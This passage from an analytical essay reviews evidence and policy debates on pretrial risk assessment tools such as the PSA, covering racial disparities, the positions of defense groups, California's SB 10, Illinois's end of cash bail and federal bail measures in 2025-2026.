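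Judges in Utah disagreed with the PSA in the opposite direction. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analyzed a newer trial of 9,855 first-arrest cases in four Utah counties. The judges made the initial bail decision from paperwork, without a hearing or any argument from a defense lawyer. They saw the charges, a short sworn statement, usually from the arresting officer, and any criminal history they chose to look up. For a random half of defendants, they also saw the PSA.

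Judges without the PSA released about 18 percent of people without cash bail, and judges with it released about 24 percent. Roughly the same share of each group was arrested again within two years, 16 and 17 percent. Judges who saw a recommendation for release on recognizance still followed it only about 28 percent of the time. These figures combine all defendants, so they do not show whether Black and white people benefited equally. Arnold Ventures, the PSA's backer, helped fund this analysis and the New York study by Goh and colleagues.

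In both trials, the PSA recommended something stricter than release on recognizance for about a third of people. Without the PSA, commissioners in Dane County imposed cash bail on about 25 percent of people, while Utah judges imposed it on about 82 percent. Similar recommendations therefore looked harsh compared with usual practice in Dane County but lenient compared with usual practice in Utah.

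The PSA's scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but local officials in each jurisdiction write the rules for turning them into recommendations. A county can recommend either bail or release with no conditions for a person in category 4.

A 2024 systematic review by Gina Vincent, Spencer Lawson and colleagues found that most studies of risk tools show no harsher treatment of minorities. This fits the Dane County trial and Stevenson's work in Kentucky, and it is evidence against the claim that tools usually make disparities worse. It is weaker evidence against the claim that tools entrench disparities, because a tool can leave an existing gap unchanged.

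### What would happen if judges obeyed

Weak effects could mean that the tools are harmless, or that judges ignore them too often for any harm or benefit to show. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, argue that courts have implemented the tools in ways that have limited their potential. So it matters what the tools would do if judges relied on them more.

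In 2019, Picard, Watkins and colleagues tested this in *Beyond the Algorithm*, a simulation study for the Center for Court Innovation, a New York nonprofit. They built a tool for research only and applied it to the records of about 175,000 people arrested in New York City in 2015. The tool used age, gender, criminal history and current charge to predict whether a person would be arrested again within two years, and sorted people into five risk categories. The researchers then calculated whom judges would have detained under different rules.

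| Rule for detention | Black | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions in 2015 | 31% | 25% | 22% |
| Top two risk categories | 37% | 29% | 18% |
| Top risk category only | 22% | 16% | 10% |
| Violent felony or domestic violence charge, no score | 21% | 19% | 15% |
| Violent felony or domestic violence charge, and top two risk categories | 13% | 14% | 13% |

The second row most clearly supports Southerland's argument. If judges had detained everyone in the top two categories, they would have jailed more Black people and fewer white people than they did. The tool was about equally accurate for both groups. But 43 percent of Black defendants had a new arrest within two years, compared with 26 percent of white defendants, and the tool placed Black defendants in the high categories more often. Southerland would add that those arrest rates partly reflect where police looked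 for crime.

Detaining only defendants in the top risk category gives a more mixed result. The detention rate falls by 9 percentage points for Black defendants, which would have kept thousands of people out of jail. But it falls by 12 points for white defendants, so Black defendants go from being 1.4 times as likely to be jailed as white defendants to more than twice as likely. Someone who cares most about reducing the number of Black people in jail would prefer this rule to the judges' actual decisions, but someone who cares most about equal treatment might not.

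The last rule nearly eliminates the gap and cuts total detention by about half. It limits which charges can lead to detention, then applies a risk score to the defendants who remain eligible. Neither part does as well alone. The charge limit without a score still leaves a 6-point gap between Black and white defendants. Picard and colleagues therefore recommend keeping risk tools but using them only in cases with serious, violent charges.

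The simulation assumes that judges would follow each rule perfectly, which judges in New York, Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah have not done. A court that adopted the last rule only as advice could get very different results. To get close to the simulated result, lawmakers would have to bar judges from detaining people on other charges, whatever their scores.

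## Should risk assessment replace cash bail?

Reformers who back pretrial tools propose that courts stop asking for money and instead give judges a score to help decide who can go home. Judges in the Kentucky, Wisconsin and Utah studies had both scores and cash bail, so those results do not show what happens when scores replace cash bail. New Jersey made that change in 2017. Southerland and Woods report that at the NYU meeting that November, the organizer Hannah Sassaman complained that people had come to think bail reform and risk scores had to go together.

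### Early support for the exchange

Five defense organizations endorsed the tools in May 2017 in the *Joint Statement in Support of the Use of Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments*, published by the National Association for Public Defense. They began by pointing out that, under cash bail, courts release Black people on recognizance less often than white people and set higher bail for them. They thought concerns about bias should shape how courts monitor the tools, not stop courts from adopting them.

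The success stories cited for risk assessment tools were weak evidence. Washington, D.C., released 90 percent of arrested people without a financial bond, but it also did not jail anyone for being unable to pay. New Jersey's release rate of about 90 percent followed two reforms, only one of which was the tool. The figures from Multnomah County, Oregon, were for juveniles.

The same organizations narrowed their endorsement two years later in their *Joint Statement* (ACCD, Gideon's Promise, NAPD, NACDL and NLADA, 2019). They dropped the success stories and the call for tools in every jurisdiction, and supported a tool only where local defenders and affected communities expected it to reduce detention and racial bias. They said courts could use it to choose the least restrictive conditions of release, but "not to justify detention." The groups explained that some defenders believed they could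 win fairer systems without scores.

The Laura and John Arnold Foundation (2018), which developed the PSA, responded to the Shared Statement on July 31, 2018. It objected to a passage suggesting that courts could hand the detention decision to a tool, saying that the PSA gives judges information they are free to ignore. It agreed that tools should be transparent, that communities should have a say, that independent researchers should regularly validate the scores, and that fundamental reform takes more than a tool. The foundation is right that judges decide, but Albright's Kentucky research suggests that nonbinding advice can still change their decisions.

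### What the Shared Statement's signers wanted

The signers prefer a system without risk scores. In the text that the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights published, every case starts from a presumption of release without conditions. A prosecutor who wants someone jailed must ask for detention openly rather than seek bail the person cannot pay. At a prompt hearing with a defense lawyer present, the prosecutor must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is likely to flee intentionally or, where state law lets courts consider danger, endangers a specific person. A general concern for community safety would not be enough, which makes this test stricter than the one the Supreme Court upheld in *Salerno*. If a judge still considers a money condition, anyone with an income below 250 percent of the federal poverty guidelines counts as unable to pay.

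Where courts keep a tool, the signers would let it recommend only release or a full hearing, never detention. Judges would not need to see unfavorable scores. The signers reasoned that "an algorithm cannot determine what level of risk warrants detention," because that is a political choice. The Supreme Court left that choice open in *Salerno*.

They would also make developers publish the source code, the anonymized training data, and every factor, weight and cutoff. Defense lawyers could check the facts entered for their clients and challenge the calculation. Tools would report the chance of success, for example that 80 percent of similar people came to all their court dates over 18 months. Participants at the NYU meeting described people with the PSA's violence flag as having a 92 percent chance of avoiding a violent arrest, rather than an 8 percent chance of one. The wording could matter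 a great deal, because a judge who sees only a "yes" beside the word "violent" could easily imagine much worse odds.

Finally, the signers want a funded community board that could work with elected officials to suspend a tool. Courts would stop using any tool unless an independent audit showed that the tool itself had reduced the number of people detained. The PSA in Dane County would probably have failed this test, since the trial found no significant change in days spent in jail.

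Participants at the 2017 meeting mostly shared these goals but disagreed about the tools. Southerland and Woods describe four camps. Some participants thought scores could restrain judges' biases or improve the culture of the courts. Others would accept scores if the underlying data were unbiased. A third camp wanted courts to reduce detention by other means, and the last thought the debate was moot because so many courts already used the tools. A substantial share of participants opposed using scores to justify detention, and nobody said bail reform was impossible without scores.

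Both sides could cite local results. Yakima County, Washington, released 20 percent more people after it improved public defense, set up a pretrial services agency and adopted a risk assessment tool. In Lucas County, Ohio, release rates fell by about 12 percent after the county adopted a tool. Southerland and Woods concluded that adopting a tool is not reform by itself.

### California tries the exchange

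California's legislature passed Senate Bill 10 (SB 10) in August 2018, a month after the Shared Statement. The law would have abolished cash bail and had local agencies assess arrested people with risk tools. That December, Southerland's center and six other organizations commented on the court rules for carrying out the law (Upturn, AI Now Institute and others, *Proposed California Rules of Court 4.10 and 4.40*, 2018). They called the law's text "disheartening." Earlier versions, which many civil rights groups had supported, required tools to distinguish deliberate failures to appear from other missed court dates and to be equally accurate across racial groups, but the final law dropped both requirements.

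One of their objections would hold even if arrest data were perfect. A judge considering detention must decide whether any condition of release would be enough to protect the public and bring the person back to court, and a risk score does not answer that question. Suppose 30 percent of people with a certain score miss court, but only 15 percent would if they got text reminders and a ride. The judge needs the 15 percent figure to decide whether that help would be enough, but the tool gives only the 30 percent figure. Developers also train tools on records from before a reform, so the scores may overstate risk once a court starts offering more help.

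The draft rules nevertheless told courts to give the score "significant weight," without defining the phrase. The organizations wanted courts to use scores only for decisions about release and supervision, and to decide detention at an individual hearing.

SB 10 never took effect. The bail industry gathered enough signatures to force a referendum, and in November 2020 about 56 percent of voters rejected the law, which was on the ballot as Proposition 25. Human Rights Watch also opposed it, largely because of the risk scores. Voters could reject Proposition 25 to save cash bail or to keep algorithms out of court, so the result is a poor measure of opinion on either. In March 2021 the California Supreme Court ruled in *In re Humphrey* that judges may not jail people solely because they cannot afford bail, but the state still has cash bail.

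### Whether judges do better without scores

The then leader of the Pretrial Justice Institute defended risk assessment tools in The Atlantic in 2018. In 2020, the institute called for courts to abolish all of them, describing their forecasts as "very weak guesses about the future" drawn from a racist system and made to look scientific.

Researchers who study risk assessment objected in an open letter, which became the basis for *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (Desmarais, Monahan and Austin, 2021). Desmarais and colleagues argued that the tools should be compared with judges who have no tool. Those judges often have only a few minutes to review a case and usually look at the same criminal record. Removing the score leaves the biased record in place and makes it harder to see how much weight each fact received. Desmarais and colleagues also think a formula is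 easier to correct than a judge's habits.

Nineteen other scholars endorsed the letter, including Christopher Slobogin, a Vanderbilt law professor who argues in his 2021 book *Just Algorithms* that properly regulated risk tools can help reduce incarceration. Another endorser, law professor Sandra Mayson, has written that any prediction based on an unequal past carries that inequality into the future, whether a person or a formula makes it. Her point is a problem for anyone who would ban the tools but still let judges jail people based on their own predictions of what those people might do.

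The article also makes a case that defense lawyers can use. Validation studies show that most released people return to court and avoid arrest, and typically no more than 3 percent are arrested for a violent crime before their case ends. A lawyer can cite those figures even in a court that doesn't use a risk assessment tool.

Desmarais and colleagues are too confident about accuracy, at least for the PSA. They rate pretrial tools' accuracy as good, including for violent crime, which does not fit the PSA's modest results in Bernalillo County or the record of its violence flag. They are more persuasive on bias. They concede that official records contain it and recommend testing tools against convictions, filed charges and self-reports as well as arrests. Convictions would leave out dropped cases but would still depend on whom police arrested.

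The two sides agree on much of the rest. Desmarais and colleagues endorse the institute's call for narrow limits on detention, thorough hearings and help getting to court.

### Southerland's conditions

Southerland's 2021 article starts from the idea that racism is a permanent feature of American institutions. The idea comes from critical race theory, a school of legal thought that studies how law sustains racial inequality. He concludes that reformers should stop expecting technology to cure racism and instead account for it whenever they design or oversee a tool. His "pragmatic abolitionist ethos" follows from this view.

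Southerland would require designers and officials to prove that a tool does no racial harm. Whether they could depends on the standard the tool must meet. Almost any tool that forecasts arrests will fail if it must produce equal results for every racial group where arrest rates differ. The Dane County trial suggests that some tools could pass if the standard is doing no worse than judges working without them. A legislature would also have to choose among the competing measures of fairness.

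Shifting the burden would still be useful under either comparison. Under Southerland's rule, the missing race data in the recent New Mexico study would have counted against the PSA. He also repeats his call for impact assessments, which NYU Law says would be modeled on environmental ones.

Southerland objects that risk scores direct attention to the conduct of accused people and away from the conduct of police, prosecutors and judges. He would also use the tools to examine those officials. Some participants at the 2017 meeting similarly proposed public ratings of judges and prosecutors based on their records. Goh and colleagues did part of this work in their New York study, though they could not fully separate bias from real differences between cases. Ratings of individual judges would have the same weakness and would rest on far fewer cases.

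Officials also have to release the data. Illinois's bail reform law requires the state to publish pretrial data, but the data were still unavailable more than four years after the deadline, according to *Accessing Pretrial Freedom*, a notice for an advocates' event from the Illinois Network for Pretrial Justice. Two legal groups sued over the delay in June 2026.

Southerland's proposal to put personal accounts ahead of numbers is harder to reconcile with the evidence. A lawyer with time to prepare can explain that a client missed court because a child was sick, which no PSA factor records. But a judge must decide whose account to believe, and in New York the large racial gap appeared in the judges' decisions, not in the tool's recommendations. Southerland himself writes that officials' discretion is full of bias. Personal accounts would therefore need the Shared Statement's other protections,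 especially a heavy burden of proof on the prosecutor.

The law professor Jessica Eaglin rejects the choice between repairing the tools and abolishing them. Her *Racializing Algorithms* argues that both responses legitimize the way race structures society through technology and law, even when their supporters make racial disparities their main concern. Her later essay *Opening the Black Box* warns against focusing on particular technologies at the expense of the legal and social structures that sustain inequality. Southerland partly agrees, since he complains that the tools encourage small repairs when the whole system needs to change. But Eaglin's objection gives little guidance to a court that must decide this year whether to show judges a score, whereas Southerland's conditions at least give it something to act on.

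### Illinois ends cash bail

Illinois ended cash bail in September 2023, when its Pretrial Fairness Act took full effect. It is the only state to have eliminated cash bail completely, according to Tuquero (2025), a reporter for PolitiFact. Prosecutors who want someone detained must petition a judge and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the person is dangerous or likely to flee and that no lesser restriction would work.

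These rules resemble the hearing that the Shared Statement's signers wanted, although Illinois did not abolish risk scores. Judges may consult a validated tool but may not detain someone based on a score alone. Illinois therefore shows that a state can replace cash bail with limits on detention instead of relying mainly on a score, though not how courts would do without any scores.

Olson, Stemen and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA*, report that in the law's first year the average jail population fell by 14 percent in Cook County (which includes Chicago) and in other urban counties, and by 25 percent in rural counties. By July 2025 the statewide total was still below its earlier level, but Cook, Lake and Kane counties were holding more people before trial than they had before the law.

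One possible reason is that judges can jail people who break the terms of their release, even when the case doesn't meet the demanding standard for initial detention. Missing a hearing can lead to up to 30 days in jail. Olson and colleagues were still investigating how much this contributed to the increase.

They also found that the combined number of people in jail before trial or under pretrial supervision had risen by 17 percent. They attribute much of the growth in supervision to a new state agency that offered it in counties where judges previously could not order it. Critics of the tools have long worried that courts would replace jail with surveillance, but in Illinois supervision spread quickly even though scores did not drive the reform.

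Judges in Cook County usually grant prosecutors' requests for detention. Miller (2026), in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup*, cites two estimates for May and June 2025. Volunteer court watchers saw judges grant about three-quarters of the requests they observed, while the prosecutor's office reported about two-thirds. The volunteers attended hearings on only 28 days, so the office's figure is probably more representative of the whole county. Racial disparities also persist, particularly among people charged with gun possession, according to O'Connor (2026), in *Illinois ended cash bail. Who gets held before trial in 2026?* Ending cash bail removed one source of unfairness but left the same institutions in charge of arrests, charges and detention.

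Three years after the change, advocates disagree about its results. The Coalition to End Money Bond's *It's Been Three Years Since the Pretrial Fairness Act Went Into Effect* (2026) emphasizes that pretrial jailing is down statewide and that judges spend more time on each case. In *Three things to know three years later*, published by Illinois Policy, a group critical of the law, Tabor and Kapoor (2026) point to an increase in new charges in Cook County while crime fell nationally. That increase deserves attention, but a before-and-after comparison in one county cannot separate the law's effect from changes in policing or prosecution.

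### Federal pressure since August 2025

President Donald Trump signed an executive order against "cashless bail" on August 25, 2025. AP's *Details on President Trump's order aimed at ending cashless bail nationwide* (2025) reports that the attorney general had 30 days to list the places that had "substantially eliminated" cash bail for crimes posing a clear threat to public safety. According to the order's text in the Federal Register (2025), those crimes include burglary, looting and vandalism as well as violent and sexual offenses. The order also tells federal agencies to identify grants and contracts in the listed places that the government could suspend or end. In October, Conduit Street's *Federal Executive Order Seeks to Target Cashless Bail* (2025), written for Maryland's counties, said the standards and consequences were still unclear.

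The House of Representatives has since passed two bills on the subject. One, the District of Columbia Cash Bail Reform Act, is aimed at the city whose release system the defense organizations had praised in 2017. It passed 237 to 179 on November 20, 2025, according to Plural Policy's *District of Columbia Cash Bail Reform Act of 2025* (2025), and went to the Senate the same day.

The House passed the Cashless Bail Reporting Act by 308 votes to 116 on May 14, 2026, and the bill reached the Senate four days later. The Washington Examiner's *114 House Democrats vote to shield cashless-bail jurisdictions from scrutiny* (2026) reports that 96 Democrats voted for the bill, so unease about cashless bail extends beyond Republicans.

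The reporting bill would have the Justice Department publish an annual list of state and local governments that allow release on recognizance or on an unsecured bond for certain offenses, according to the summary in Voteview's *119th Congress > House > Vote 531* (2026). An unsecured bond is a promise to pay if the person misses court, with no money due upfront. Inclusion on the list does not depend on whether a judge used a risk score, so a county that uses the PSA to decide whom to release could appear alongside one that follows the Shared Statement and uses no tool.
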